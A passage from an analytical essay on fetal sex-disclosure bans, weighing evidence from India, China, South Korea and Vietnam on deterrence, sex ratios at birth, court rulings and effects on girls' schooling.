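The fine can do little to deter doctors, so any real deterrence has to come from prison and the loss of the licence. Even if the courts imposed the 10,000-rupee maximum for a first offence after every test, a doctor charging 35,000 would still make 25,000 each time.

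Neither of those has a market price, so the costs of punishment in this table are illustrative assumptions. The assumptions are that an unqualified operator would give up 1.5 million rupees to avoid three years in prison, and that a doctor, who would also lose a well-paid profession, would give up 10 million. The unqualified operator's fee and volume fall within the ranges reported near Pune. The doctor's fee comes from the Gurugram hospital, and the doctor's volume is also assumed. For simplicity, both are assumed to keep the whole fee.

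| | Unqualified operator | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per test | 10,000 rupees | 40,000 rupees |
| Tests per month | 20 | 5 |
| Monthly income from tests | 200,000 rupees | 200,000 rupees |
| Cost of punishment | 1.5 million rupees | 10 million rupees |
| Chance of punishment per test that cancels the gain | 1 in 150 | 1 in 250 |
| Months of sales that cover the cost of punishment | 7.5 | 50 |

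On these assumptions, the unqualified operator earns back the price of a basic portable scanner in a month and the cost of a full prison sentence in under eight. The business would lose money only if police caught him sooner. The man arrested near Pune said he had been working since 2024, or for at least 16 months. At 200,000 rupees a month, he would have taken about 3.2 million, more than twice the assumed cost of the maximum sentence. At 40 tests a month, the middle of the police estimate, he would have covered that cost in less than four months.

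How much doing many tests protects an operator depends on how the police find offenders. If the main danger is that clients and drivers talk, each extra test adds to the risk of being caught. If the main danger is occasional inspections, a busy operator runs much the same risk as a less busy one but collects many more fees.

The value of p is unknown but can be roughly estimated. Suppose that sex-selective abortions have fallen to a tenth of Pew's average, or 45,000 a year, and that there are two tests for each one, since about half of fetuses are boys. If 40% of the 61 cases a year for communicating the sex end in conviction, about one test in 3,700 leads to punishment. The expected cost per test is then about 2,700 rupees for the doctor and 400 for the unqualified operator, both below the cheapest reported fee. Counting all of the roughly 205 cases registered under the Act each year raises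 these costs to about 9,100 and 1,400 rupees, still far below the 40,000 and 10,000 that they charge.

This leaves out the losses that come from being caught but not convicted, such as a seized machine or legal fees. Doctors can also lose their registration during a trial, and a well-publicised sting may frighten them more than the true odds justify. But arrest doesn't stop everyone. Officials who raided a brick kiln where a scan cost 35,000 rupees found that police had arrested two of the men involved for the same offence the year before (The Tribune's *Interstate gender determination racket busted in Ghaziabad, two agents held*).

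Politicians tend to respond by raising the penalty (C), which is cheaper than raising the chance of punishment (p). Vietnam's health ministry proposed raising the maximum fine for assisting sex selection from 30 million dong to 100 million, though the largest fine in the decree of May 2026 is still 30 million. Maharashtra's health minister said in July 2026 that the state would extend its organised-crime law to the families of those who have the test, according to the Marathi news outlet Pudhari News. This could easily backfire, because families facing harsher sentences have even more reason to keep quiet, which lowers p. Tougher licence penalties deter doctors but leave the trade to people who have no licence to lose. The unqualified operators in this year's cases fit that pattern, although they may just be easier to catch.

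Haryana's reward for informers looks more promising. It pays 100,000 rupees for credible information that leads to action, twice the price of the test in Gaya. A doctor who speaks in code to one family has to trust only that family, but each member of a broker network has to trust everyone else in it. Police booked 13 people in the Amroha case. The ban has pushed the trade out of clinics and into long chains of drivers, go-betweens and householders, so more people might claim the reward.

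If enforcement makes testing riskier but doesn't drive out every provider, those who remain can charge more, and some couples will forgo the test, mostly those who are poor or don't much mind having a girl. A labourer earning, say, 400 rupees a day would need less than two weeks' pay for the 5,000-rupee test but nearly three months' pay for the 35,000-rupee trip to Amroha. Some families will borrow the money, and some will buy a cheaper test from a man with a recorded video. A couple with $14,200 for a clinic in Bangkok can avoid the brokers.

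## Whether the bans changed how many girls were born

Scans were on sale in vans and farmhouses, and many people in India concluded that the ban had failed. The census appeared to support them. In 1991, five years before the national ban took effect, India had 945 girls aged 0 to 6 for every 1,000 boys. It had 927 in 2001 and 918 in 2011, according to census maps from UNFPA, the United Nations Population Fund. (The figure of 914 that The Hindu and other newspapers reported in 2011 was the provisional count.) In 2011 G.K. Pillai, the top civil servant in India's home ministry, said that forty years of government measures had had no impact on the child sex ratio.

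Nandi and Deolalikar (2013), in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?*, dispute this. The ratio might have fallen further without the ban, so comparing 2001 with 1991 cannot show whether the ban worked. (Their paper gives the 1991 ratio as 953 in one place and 945 in another. The census figure is 945.)

### Why the ratio could fall under a working ban

Tests for fetal sex became cheaper in the 1980s and 1990s, and shrinking families gave couples more reason to want them. By chance alone, a couple with five children has about a 97% chance of at least one son. With two children the chance is only 76%, so couples who want a small family and insist on a son are more likely to pay for a test. The village data in Nandi and Deolalikar's study fit this account. Where more women could read, the child sex ratio tended to fall, probably because educated women have fewer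 children. In the study's most flexible model, the arrival of a registered medical practitioner in a village is associated with a drop of about 8 girls per 1,000 boys. A ban that only slowed the decline would still have left the ratio lower in 2001 than in 1991.

An improvement in the sex ratio is just as hard to interpret. Ahankari, Myles and colleagues (2015), in *Banning of fetal sex determination and changes in sex ratio in India*, studied 32 years of registered births in Maharashtra. The sex ratio at birth rose from 111 boys per 100 girls in 1980 to 124 in 2003, then fell to 116 by 2011. They suggest that the 2003 amendments to the national law finally made tests harder to get. The timing fits, but the study has no comparison group, so something else that changed around then could have caused the fall.

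The registers are also an unreliable measure of the level of the sex ratio. The census-based estimates in UNFPA's maps put Maharashtra's sex ratio at birth in 2004–10 at 896 girls per 1,000 boys, or about 112 boys per 100 girls. The registers show more boys per 100 girls than that in each of those years, which suggests that parents registered sons more reliably than daughters. If registration of girls improved after 2003, some of the recovery may reflect better registration rather than a change in births.

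Other before-and-after comparisons are less favourable to the ban. Pörtner (2015), in *Sex-Selective Abortions, Fertility, and Birth Spacing*, compared Hindu women in 1985–94 with those in 1995–2006. Among women with at least eight years of schooling, the main users of sex selection, the predicted lifetime number of abortions rose by 6%, even though they had fewer children. He concludes that the legal steps did not reverse the practice. That may be true, but the comparison does not show whether the rise would have been larger without them.

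### Maharashtra and its neighbours

Nandi and Deolalikar estimated what would have happened without the national ban by comparing Maharashtra with its neighbouring states. Maharashtra banned the tests in 1988, and a very similar national ban took effect in 1996, so between the 1991 and 2001 censuses the law changed in the neighbouring states but not in Maharashtra. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the two places over that period. Maharashtra can serve as the comparison group even though it already had a ban, because its legal position stayed the same.

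The data cover more than half a million villages and about 1,500 towns. The clearest example compares villages in districts on either side of Maharashtra's border, leaving out the sub-districts that touch it. In the Maharashtra villages, the average child sex ratio fell from 965.1 to 938.5. In the villages across the border, where the ban was new, it fell from 989.0 to 982.2.

Change in newly covered villages = 982.2 − 989.0 = −6.8

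Change in Maharashtra villages = 938.5 − 965.1 = −26.6

Estimated effect = −6.8 − (−26.6) = 19.8 girls per 1,000 boys

The subtraction assumes that without the national ban, the ratio in the newly covered neighbouring villages would also have fallen by 26.6 girls per 1,000 boys. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. The ratio in those villages did not rise, so the whole estimated benefit is a decline that the ban is assumed to have prevented.

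Nandi and Deolalikar then adjusted for changes in literacy, caste, irrigation, schools, clinics, roads and other features of each village, and the estimate barely changed, to 19.9. They repeated the analysis for other groups of villages and for towns.

| Places compared | Fall in Maharashtra | Fall where the ban was new | Difference | Adjusted estimate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages right at the border | 20.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 13.1 | No |
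| Villages in border districts, but not at the border | 26.6 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 19.9 | At 10% only |
| Villages in neighbouring states, away from border districts | 34.3 | 7.2 | 27.1 | 26.4 | Yes |
| All villages in Maharashtra and neighbouring states | 28.4 | 7.5 | 20.9 | 21.7 | Yes |
| All villages in the major states | 28.4 | 8.8 | 19.6 | 23.3 | Yes |
| Towns in border districts | 40.1 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 17.1 | No |
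| Towns in neighbouring states, away from border districts | 42.0 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 20.5 | No |
| All towns in Maharashtra and neighbouring states | 40.9 | 23.7 | 17.2 | 19.9 | No |
| All towns in the major states | 40.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 13.9 | Yes |

"Yes" means that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the ban had no effect.

The border estimate of 13.1 is imprecise and not close to zero, so it is compatible with an effect there about as large as elsewhere, but also with couples having travelled for the test. Between 1988 and 1996, a couple in a Maharashtra border village could go to a clinic in the next state, where the test was still legal. If they did, the national ban would have affected them as much as their neighbours across the border, leaving little difference to measure. Haryana's officials now try to stop the same kind of displacement across state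 lines.

The urban estimates are about the same size as the rural ones, but the evidence for them looks weak. The smaller urban samples contain only 193, 342 and 535 towns, so few that chance could produce differences of this size.

Nandi and Deolalikar summarise the effect as 14 to 26 more girls per 1,000 boys. The lower figure, 13.7, comes from a model of all villages in which the ban's effect can vary with village characteristics. They mention in a footnote that the same model often gives statistically insignificant results for the smaller groups of villages. They do not print those results, so the range leaves out some of the less favourable ones.

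They calculate from the 13.7 figure that the ban saved at least 106,000 girls, about 81,500 in villages and 24,500 in towns. This seems far too low for the effect they report. India had 163.8 million children aged 0 to 6 in 2001, according to Deccan Herald, of whom about 85 million were boys. Even without Maharashtra, an extra 13.7 girls per 1,000 boys comes to about a million. Their footnote does not give enough of the calculation to explain the gap. If the effect is real, 106,000 is a safe minimum, but the number of girls saved is much less certain than the figure makes it look.

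### Was Maharashtra a fair comparison?

The data cover half a million villages, but the law varied only between states, and one of the two groups being compared contained only Maharashtra. A boom in private clinics there, or anything else particular to the state, would look the same in these data as an effect of the ban elsewhere. Nandi and Deolalikar adjust their margins of error for the small number of states, but this does not make up for having only one state in that group.

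They checked the parallel trends assumption against birth histories from household surveys and found the evidence "not fully conclusive". The figures vary a lot from year to year, partly because the samples are small and mothers misremember. The census data also show that the two groups of villages were developing differently. In the border-district comparison, the share of villages with a paved road rose by 40 percentage points in Maharashtra and by 14 across the border. The share with a registered medical practitioner hardly changed in Maharashtra but rose by 11 points in the neighbouring villages. The adjusted estimates account for roads and doctors, but not for differences the census did not record.

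Guo, Das Gupta and Li (2013), in *"Missing Girls" in China and India*, add that Indian censuses miss more girls than boys, and that the size of this error changes from one census to the next. If the error changed differently in Maharashtra than elsewhere, it would distort the estimate. They also point out that the national ban took effect halfway through the decade, and that officials enforced it more seriously only after the 2001 census results caused a public outcry. Even the low estimate implies that a law officials barely enforced cut the shortage of girls by more than a third, which would be surprising. Against a natural ratio of 950 girls per 1,000 boys, India was short of 23 girls per 1,000 boys in 2001, and on the low estimate it would have been short of about 37 without the ban.

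The timing of the two laws creates a more serious problem. The child sex ratio covers seven years of births, so a single census can include children from pregnancies both before and after a ban. By Nandi and Deolalikar's count, Maharashtra's law covered about 57% of the age group in 1991, because it came too late to affect children aged 4 to 6. By 2001 it covered everyone, a rise of 43 percentage points. In the neighbouring states, coverage under the national ban rose from zero to about 70% over the same period, only 27 points more than the rise in Maharashtra.

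If the ban worked equally well everywhere, 27 percentage points of extra coverage would have to account for the whole gap of 20 girls per 1,000 boys. Full coverage would then add 20 ÷ 0.27, or about 74 girls per 1,000 boys, which is over three times the national shortage in 2001. Nandi and Deolalikar say that the partial coverage in 1991 makes their estimate too low. But the correction is so large that it seems more likely that much of the gap came from a separate decline in Maharashtra.

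That decline continued after 2001. UNFPA's estimates of the sex ratio at birth in Maharashtra fell by 19 points between 1994–2000 and 2004–10. In the five neighbouring states, they fell by an average of 8 points, rising in Gujarat and Karnataka and falling in the other three. Some of the difference between Maharashtra and its neighbours could still be due to the national ban, because the earlier period includes births from before 1996. But the same pattern would appear if Maharashtra's ratio had been falling faster for reasons unrelated to the ban.

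The estimate is more believable if Maharashtra's own 1988 ban did nothing, because the state's partial coverage then no longer matters and the effect of full coverage by the national ban falls to about 28. Das Gupta mentions a 2016 conference paper by Shreya Bhattacharjee that found little impact from the Maharashtra ban. But this would mean that a nearly identical law failed in Maharashtra and succeeded in neighbouring states. The 1988 ban could have failed because couples could cross the border, but the national ban removed that option, so Maharashtra should then have improved too. Instead, it did worse than its neighbours. Nandi and Deolalikar themselves think the 1988 ban worked, because they see a break in Maharashtra's survey figures after it.

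### Studies that date each birth

*The Unintended Effects of a Ban on Sex-Selective Abortion on Infant Mortality* (Nandi, 2015) uses mothers' birth histories from a large survey in 2002–04. These histories date each birth, so the study avoids the blurred age groups and can separate births before the national ban from births after it. Nandi found that the ban made newborns significantly more likely to be girls. He also looked at infant deaths, because families who could not abort a girl might neglect her after birth. The ban generally did not change girls' infant mortality relative to boys', although some of his additional analyses show a small increase.

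This is better evidence that the ban affected births themselves, but it relies on the same comparison state. In *Unwanted daughters*, Rastogi and Sharma (2022) name that as the weakness of both studies. They added Jammu and Kashmir as a second comparison state and estimated that the ban raised the chance of a later child being a girl by 2.5 percentage points in families whose first child was a girl, relative to families whose first child was a boy. With so few comparison states, a result like this would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Across all second and later births, the estimated rise was 0.3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

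Nandi, Kalantry and Citro (2014), in *Sex-selective Abortion Bans are Not Associated with Changes in Sex Ratios*, studied laws in the US states of Illinois and Pennsylvania that prohibit abortions sought because of the fetus's sex. They compared the sex ratio among Asian newborns there with the ratio in neighbouring states and found no change after the bans. In Illinois, the ratio was not skewed towards boys even before the ban. In Pennsylvania, it was slightly skewed both before and after. Because these laws target the motive for an abortion and still let doctors tell parents the sex, they are a poor guide to what a disclosure ban would do in India.

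### China's Care for Girls campaign

In the 2000s, China enforced its ban on sex selection harder than any other country has. The government started its Care for Girls campaign in one city in 2000, tried it in one county in each of 24 provinces in 2003–05, and ran it nationally from 2006. It penalised clinics, doctors, officials and couples. Unlike India, it could also use a network of local family planning workers who already kept track of pregnancies.

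These workers concentrated on women expecting a second child. Most couples the government allowed to have a second child already had a daughter, so they had the strongest reason to select for a son. In the 2000 census, the sex ratio was 107.1 boys per 100 girls among first births, which is close to natural, but 151.9 among second births. Only 23% of births were second births, which kept the workload manageable.

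In the 24 pilot counties, the average recorded ratio fell from 133.8 in 2000 to 119.6 in 2005, Guo and colleagues report. This may not mean the pilots worked, because the government had chosen counties with high ratios, and unusually high figures tend to fall back anyway. Local officials also supplied data on their own performance and faced penalties if it was poor, which gave them a reason to report lower ratios.

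The 2010 census allows a better test because it came after four years of the national campaign. Das Gupta compares it with the earlier census by birth order.

| Boys per 100 girls | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| First births | 107.1 | 113.7 |
| Second births | 151.9 | 130.3 |
| Third and later births | 159.4 | 158.4 |
| All births | 119.9 | 121.0 |

Sex selection fell sharply at the births that workers monitored, though the ratio there was still far above normal, at 130 boys per 100 girls. Selection rose at first births, which were unmonitored, and the overall ratio did not improve.

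A rough calculation shows how a modest rise in the sex ratio at first births could cancel a large fall at second births. Das Gupta says that nearly two-thirds of births in 2010 were first births. Suppose that 650 of every 1,000 births were first births and 300 were second births. The lower ratio at second births means about 11 more girls among the 300, while the higher ratio at first births means about 10 fewer among the 650. That leaves a gain of about one girl per 1,000 births, and even this disappeared because second births, where selection was still much heavier, had become a larger share of the total.

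Das Gupta's explanation is that couples knew a family planning worker would watch their second pregnancy if their first child was a girl. Those determined to have a son therefore used sex selection in the first pregnancy instead of waiting for the second. They could still find someone to do the scan and the abortion, despite the penalties.

The shift may also have happened because couples who expected to have only one child wanted to select at the first birth, whether or not anyone was watching the second. Pörtner found that selection also moved to earlier births in India, where nobody monitored second pregnancies in this way. Das Gupta rejects the idea that stricter limits on family size caused the change in China, because the average number of children per woman fell only slightly, from 1.44 in 1999 to 1.37 in 2009. The regional pattern also supports her account, since the fall at second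 births was sharp where the government generally allowed one child, or a second only after a girl, and much weaker in ethnic minority areas where it allowed two or more.

The 2010 census undercounted infants. It recorded 15.7 million one-year-olds but only 13.8 million children under one, because parents and officials had reasons to hide births that broke the rules. If some couples hid a first daughter to keep their chance of a son, the recorded ratio for first births would rise without any extra abortions. The census is less likely to miss older children, and among children aged 0 to 4 the ratio of boys to girls fell by nearly 1% over the decade. Guo and colleagues attribute at least part of that improvement to better survival among girls after birth, and they do not think that more girls were being born.

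After the census results, the government intensified its campaign. Between August 2011 and May 2012, officials investigated 6,700 cases and punished about 2,400 people, far more than India does. But the government had planned to reach a normal sex ratio at birth by 2015, and now aimed only for 115. Guo and colleagues think that monitoring every pregnancy could bring the ratio down, because sex selection could not shift to an unmonitored birth. In her later paper, Das Gupta calls this enormously labour-intensive and doubts that any government other than China's could even consider it.

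### How large was the effect?

India's ban probably led to the birth of some girls whose parents would otherwise have aborted them. Both studies that date each birth suggest this, and it makes sense that a ban would have some effect even with few prosecutions. Some doctors obey the law because it is the law, and brokers and secrecy raise the price of a test from those who don't.

The size of the effect is much less certain. An effect of 20 girls per 1,000 boys, near the middle of Nandi and Deolalikar's range, is probably too high, because it is right only if the ban explains the whole difference between Maharashtra's decline and the smaller decline elsewhere. Rastogi and Sharma's pooled figure of 0.3 percentage points corresponds to about 11 girls per 1,000 boys among second and later births, and less among all births. For the whole country, an effect between zero and 15 girls per 1,000 boys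 seems reasonable, with the lower half of that range more likely than the upper.

If the ban raised births by 7 girls per 1,000 boys, it would have added about 85,000 girls a year around 2001. Pew estimates that sex-selective abortions averaged 450,000 a year after 2000. If both figures are roughly right, the ban prevented about one in six of the sex-selective abortions that would otherwise have happened, and in the other five the parents learned the sex despite the ban.

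These estimates apply to the weak early version of the law. The 2003 amendments strengthened it, but they took effect at the same time in all the states under the national Act. The stronger version is harder to evaluate because researchers cannot compare those states with a neighbouring state where the old rules continued.

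## Long-run sex ratios and the decline of son preference

South Korea looks like the most encouraging case for disclosure bans because its sex ratio at birth returned to normal while its ban was still in force. The ratio peaked at 116.5 boys per 100 girls in 1990, three years after the ban began. It stayed above 110 until 2000 and has been in the natural range since 2008, according to The Korea Times' *Koreans’ preference for sons plummets as more say they want daughters* (2025).

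The sex ratio took longest to recover among third and later children. *Sex-Ratio-at-Birth Imbalances and the Sex Ratio at Marriage in Korea* (Cho, 2024) puts the 1990 ratio for these births at 193.7 boys per 100 girls. At the natural ratio, that many boys would come with about 184 girls, so roughly 46% of the expected girls were missing. Das Gupta gives a ratio of 141 for 2002, fifteen years into the ban, when 26% were still missing. By 2013 the ratio had fallen to 108.0 (Yoo, Hayford and Agadjanian, 2016, *Old Habits Die Hard?*), and the missing share to about 3%.

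Both 1990 and 2002 were Years of the Horse, when some Korean parents avoided having girls because they believed girls born then would make poor wives. Those years' sex ratios therefore probably overstate the usual level of sex selection at the time. This makes the ban harder to judge, because the government also suspended eight doctors' licences in 1990, and the ratio would probably have dropped in 1991 even without the suspensions.

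Lee and Smith (2018), in *Fertility Behaviors in South Korea and Their Association with Ultrasound Prenatal Sex*, used census records to track the share of boys among newborns. Among third and later births, the share rose sharply between 1985 and 1995, then fell, but remained higher than biology can explain. They treat screening as freely available until 1995 and prohibited afterwards, which fits the tightening of enforcement in 1994 much better than the passage of the law in 1987. If the ban did reduce sex selection, it probably did so only after the government began enforcing it more strictly.

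### What else changed in South Korea

South Korea banned disclosure everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare areas with and without a ban, as they can with Maharashtra and its neighbours. Das Gupta found no rigorous evaluation of the South Korean ban. The government was also trying to reduce parents' preference for sons. The table lists the main rival explanations, mostly from Das Gupta and from Yoo and colleagues.

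| Possible cause | Timing | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure ban | 1987, with licence suspensions in 1990 and tighter enforcement from 1994 | Sex selection at third and later births fell after the mid-1990s | The ratio at those births was still 141 in 2002 |
| Family law | Equal inheritance in the 1989 reform; end of male family headship in 2005 | A son became less necessary as an heir | No good estimate of the effect on births; the 2005 change came late |
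| Media campaigns | Mid-1990s onwards | Studies in India link television to weaker son preference | They began at about the same time as the tighter enforcement |
| Urban work, incomes and pensions | Gradual | Parents depend less on a son for farm work and support in old age | The ratio rose in the 1980s despite rapid development |

Women's employment is a weaker explanation than education. The share of women in the labour force stayed at around 50% for the two decades before 2013, whereas women's college enrolment rose from 22.5% in 1980 to 65.4% in 2000.

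Everything in the table except the ban would work mainly by weakening son preference, and surveys show that this preference did weaken. Das Gupta reports that the share of women who said they "must have a son" fell from 48% in the 1980s to 17% by the mid-2000s. Gallup asked Koreans which sex they would choose if they could have only one child. The share preferring a son fell from 58% in 1992 to 15% in 2024, while the share preferring a daughter rose from 10% to 28%.

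Son preference also declined within generations. In 1992, 42% of Koreans in their twenties preferred a son. By 2024, when many of them had reached their fifties, 14% of people in their fifties did. Care in old age may be part of the reason. Choi (2025), in *‘Every parent needs a daughter’*, cites a small survey of people caring at home for relatives with dementia, in which 42% of the carers were daughters and 15% were sons.

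South Korea's sex ratio rose in the 1980s even though parents already wanted sons less. Chung and Das Gupta (2007), in *The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea*, attribute the rise to improving sex-selection technology. Fewer couples insisted on a son, but those who did found it easier to get one, and this had the larger effect on the sex ratio until the mid-1990s. Chung and Das Gupta also found that son preference weakened across society, including among people whose own circumstances had not changed. Yoo and colleagues similarly found, using surveys of about 40,000 married women between 1991 and 2012, that changes in the women's education, work and other characteristics did not explain the decline in son preference.

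Yoo and colleagues also provide some support for the ban. They found that son preference was still substantial in 2012 and a woman's intention to have a third child still depended on the sex of her first two. The sex ratio was normal by then, so the ban may have been stopping parents from acting on their preference. They leave open how much of the recovery came from changing attitudes and how much from regulation.

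A couple who would have another child in the hope of a son would not necessarily abort a daughter. In the latest Gallup survey, 21% of people in Britain preferred a son, only slightly fewer than the 24% in China, yet Britain has no comparable shortage of girls. South Koreans now favour daughters by almost two to one, but this has not produced a shortage of boys.

A rough comparison suggests that falling demand for sons could explain the recovery in Korea's sex ratio even if the ban had no effect. The share of women who felt they must have a son fell by about 65% between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, while the share of girls missing among third and later births fell by about 45% between 1990 and 2002. The comparison is rough because couples who went on to have a third child in 2002 probably wanted sons more than most couples did.

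### How the Korean ban ended

In July 2008 the Constitutional Court of Korea ruled that the ban was too broad. The complaints came from a father whose obstetrician had refused to tell him the sex of the fetus and from an obstetrician whose licence the government had suspended for revealing fetal sex. According to the court's official summary, *Case on the Prohibition of Revealing the Sex of a Fetus* (2008), the court accepted that preventing sex-selective abortion is a legitimate aim. But it considered abortion impossible in the latter half of pregnancy, so it found that the ban in those months limited doctors' work and parents' access to information for no benefit.

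The court told parliament to revise the law rather than striking it down outright, which would have let doctors reveal the sex early in pregnancy too. Three justices would have struck it down, since the criminal law already punished abortion. Another justice would have kept the ban for the whole pregnancy, because he thought some parents could still obtain a late abortion. Parliament amended the law on 31 December 2009 to prohibit disclosure only up to 32 weeks.

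Many accounts say that the ban simply ended in 2008. The Jerusalem Post's *South Korea ends ban on doctors revealing sex of babies* does so in its headline, although its text says that the court objected to a ban covering the entire pregnancy. Das Gupta also dates the end of the ban to the court's 2008 ruling, and adds that the sex ratio did not rise afterwards. The change did not test what happens without a ban, because parents who learn the sex at 33 weeks can hardly act on it. The ratio would have stayed the same whether or not the ban was working.

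The ban finally ended on 28 February 2024, when the court struck down the 32-week rule by six votes to three. According to Kim (김), writing for a Korean legal newspaper, the majority said that when the shortage of girls was severe, it could be reasonable to treat disclosure as a step towards abortion. But since 2014 (another Year of the Horse), the ratio had been normal even among third and later births. A 2021 government survey had also found no meaningful link between abortion and the sex of the fetus.

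The majority added that the ban was no longer followed or enforced. Many parents learned the sex before 32 weeks, yet prosecutors had received no referrals and brought no charges in ten years. The justices concluded that the sex ratio was normal because people's values had changed, and that the ban was not protecting fetuses.

This argument is strong for the ban's last decade. Some doctors obeyed, but their patients could go elsewhere. Daum News' *Why are Koreans not told their baby's sex?* quotes a woman, 15 weeks pregnant, whose doctor was known for not telling patients the sex. She went to another hospital and learned that she was having a girl. The court's evidence is much weaker for the 1990s, when more parents wanted to select their baby's sex and the government was pursuing doctors.

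The three dissenting justices wanted parliament to set an earlier cut-off because they thought immediate repeal would leave fetuses unprotected. By then the argument that the criminal law was enough to protect them no longer held, because abortion had ceased to be a crime in January 2021. Parliament deleted the void clause in December 2024 by 280 votes to none, with six abstentions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pink?*.

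The ratio was 104.7 in 2022 and 105.1 in 2023, the last full year before the ruling. For most babies born in the first half of 2024, the ruling came too late in the pregnancy for parents to act on the information, so 2025 is the first full year that could show an effect. Since so many doctors were already telling parents the sex, a jump would be surprising.

### Recent ratios in other countries

None of the other countries with a ban has reached a normal ratio. The table converts the figures to boys per 100 girls.

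| Place | Period | Girls per 1,000 boys | Boys per 100 girls | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2023 | 951 | 105.1 | National statistics |
| India | 2022–24 | 918 | 108.9 | Sample survey |
| Maharashtra | 2022–24 | 899 | 111.2 | Sample survey |
| Haryana | 2022–24 | 885 | 113.0 | Sample survey |
| Haryana | 2024 | 910 | 109.9 | Registered births |
| Vietnam | 2025 | 909 | 110.0 | Health ministry |
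| China | 2020 | 898 | 111.3 | Census |

Maharashtra banned disclosure eight years before the rest of India but is still among the five major states with the fewest girls at birth. NDTV reports that the state's ratio rose from 876 girls per 1,000 boys in 2018–20 to 899, while the rural ratio rose from 888 to 910 and the urban ratio fell from 908 to 885. The earlier figures cannot all be right, because a state's overall ratio cannot be lower than both its rural and urban ratios. The reported urban decline therefore needs checking.

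In Haryana, where officials run many decoy operations, the registered sex ratio at birth rose from 832 in 2012 to 923 in 2019, then slipped to 910 by 2024, according to Singh's *Alarming drop*. Singh cites experts who associate the rise with a national campaign for girls that began in 2015, but the largest one-year rise, 36 points, came in 2013, before it started. The fall since 2019 is also small compared with the gap between official sources. The registered ratio for 2022–24 averages about 914, while the sample survey gives 885 for the same years.

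Vietnam's sex ratio at birth rose from 112.2 boys per 100 girls in 2016 to 114.8 in 2018, then fell to 110 in 2025. These figures come from a draft government plan described in Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam targets natural sex ratio at birth by 2035* (2026). The plan aims for a ratio below 109 by 2030. Vietnam's 2003 ban was in force throughout this period. The heavier fines and the new Population Law date from 2026, so they cannot have caused the fall.

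China's 2020 census recorded 111.3 boys per 100 girls, down from around 120 in 2010. From 2016, the government allowed all couples a second child, which gave parents who wanted a son another chance to have one without sex selection. It is therefore hard to credit the disclosure ban with much of the fall.

### Supply and demand

Yoo and colleagues cite the demographer Christophe Guilmoto, who identified three conditions for a skewed sex ratio: a strong preference for sons, small families, and access to technology that reveals the sex of a fetus. Japanese parents also traditionally preferred sons, but most families there had become small before the technology arrived, and the country's sex ratio never became skewed. A disclosure ban acts only on the third condition. If the other two change at the same time, as they did in South Korea and China, researchers cannot tell from the national trend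 how much the ban contributed.

Even a useful ban could have an effect too small to see in these figures. Suppose the Korean ban prevented a tenth of sex-selective abortions in 1990. Without it, the ratio would have been about 118 instead of 116.5, a difference too small to detect in a Year of the Horse. The ban may also have reduced demand by signalling that sex selection was wrong, in which case dividing the credit between supply and demand is partly artificial.

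The Korean figures show that a country can keep a normal sex ratio while barely enforcing its ban, provided few parents want to select for sex. Das Gupta favours policies that reduce this demand directly, and evidence supports some of them. Studies in India found that access to television reduced son preference, and an evaluation of a rural pension scheme in China found a measurable effect on the sex ratio at birth. By contrast, evaluations of two Indian schemes that paid parents of daughters found them quite ineffective, and Das Gupta worries that such payments imply that a girl is a burden requiring compensation.

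Sex selection may also become less appealing over time, because it leaves many sons without a wife. Cho estimates that South Korea had 19.6% more unmarried men than unmarried women in 2021. Some of that surplus comes from falling births rather than sex selection, because Korean men tend to marry women about three years younger, and when births are falling there are fewer younger women to marry.

Chung and Das Gupta suggested in 2007 that sex ratios in India and China might begin to fall before those countries became as rich as South Korea, because both governments were campaigning against son preference. Their suggestion now looks at least partly right. But in the latest Gallup survey, 39% of Indians still preferred a son, compared with 15% of South Koreans, so India could not safely drop its ban just because South Korea did.

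## What the bans cost girls, patients and doctors

India has more reason than South Korea to keep its ban, but the ban also has drawbacks. The most obvious worry is that a couple who would have aborted a daughter may instead raise one they didn't want, and feed her less or take her out of school early. They may also go on having children until they have a son, which leaves less for each child.

### Girls' schooling

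Rastogi and Sharma looked for such effects in India's 2015–16 national health survey, using the birth histories of about 235,000 women and data on the education of about 700,000 people born between 1989 and 2002. They compared the states that the national ban newly covered in 1996 with Maharashtra and with Jammu and Kashmir, which had no ban until it passed its own in 2002.

They estimate that the share of girls among births rose by 2.5 percentage points, based on a comparison of later children in families with a first-born girl and families with a first-born boy. Few couples select the sex of their first child, so chance largely determines which group a family is in, but couples with a first-born girl are much more likely to abort a later daughter.

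For schooling, they compared girls with boys. The table shows the changes associated with the ban, in percentage points.

| | Girls | Boys | Girls relative to boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished grade 10 | +4.4 (not significant) | +6.5 | −2.3 |
| Finished grade 12 | +4.3 (not significant) | +7.7 | −3.5 |
| Entered university | +2.3 (not significant) | +5.4 | −3.2 |

The last column comes from a separate model, so it differs slightly from the gap between the first two. Girls fell behind because boys' schooling rose while girls' showed no clear change. Rastogi and Sharma think families who had more daughters than they wanted concentrated their money on their sons.

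Whether girls' own schooling improved depends on the comparison state. Compared with Maharashtra alone, the share finishing grade 10 rose by 7.8 points for girls and 9.5 for boys. Compared with Jammu and Kashmir alone, it did not change for girls and rose by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points for boys. The gap between girls and boys is more reliable because it is similar in both comparisons. But after correcting for having only two comparison states, gaps as large as those in the table would arise by chance 10% to 16% of the time.

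The gaps also look too large for the number of girls the ban added. If it added 7 girls per 1,000 boys, fewer than 1% of girls were born because of it. Even if none of them finished grade 10, the share of all girls who finish would fall by less than one percentage point. These girls have not lost any schooling, since without the ban they would not have been born. Most of the gap would have to come from girls who would have been born anyway and whose parents spent less on them, or from something unrelated to the ban.

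Age is another problem, because people born after the ban were roughly 13 to 19 at the time of the survey and few of them could have entered university. Rastogi and Sharma got similar results after leaving out everyone born in 2000 or later, but the oldest people born after the ban were still only about 19.

If unwanted daughters explain the gap, it should be wider in families with a first-born girl. It was about 4 points wider for university entry, but no wider for finishing grade 10 or 12. However, this test leaves out women who had married and moved away, whose schooling probably differed. The results by birth order fit the theory better. In the poorer 60% of households, later-born girls fell 8.7 points behind later-born boys in finishing grade 12, while first-born girls did not fall significantly behind first-born boys.

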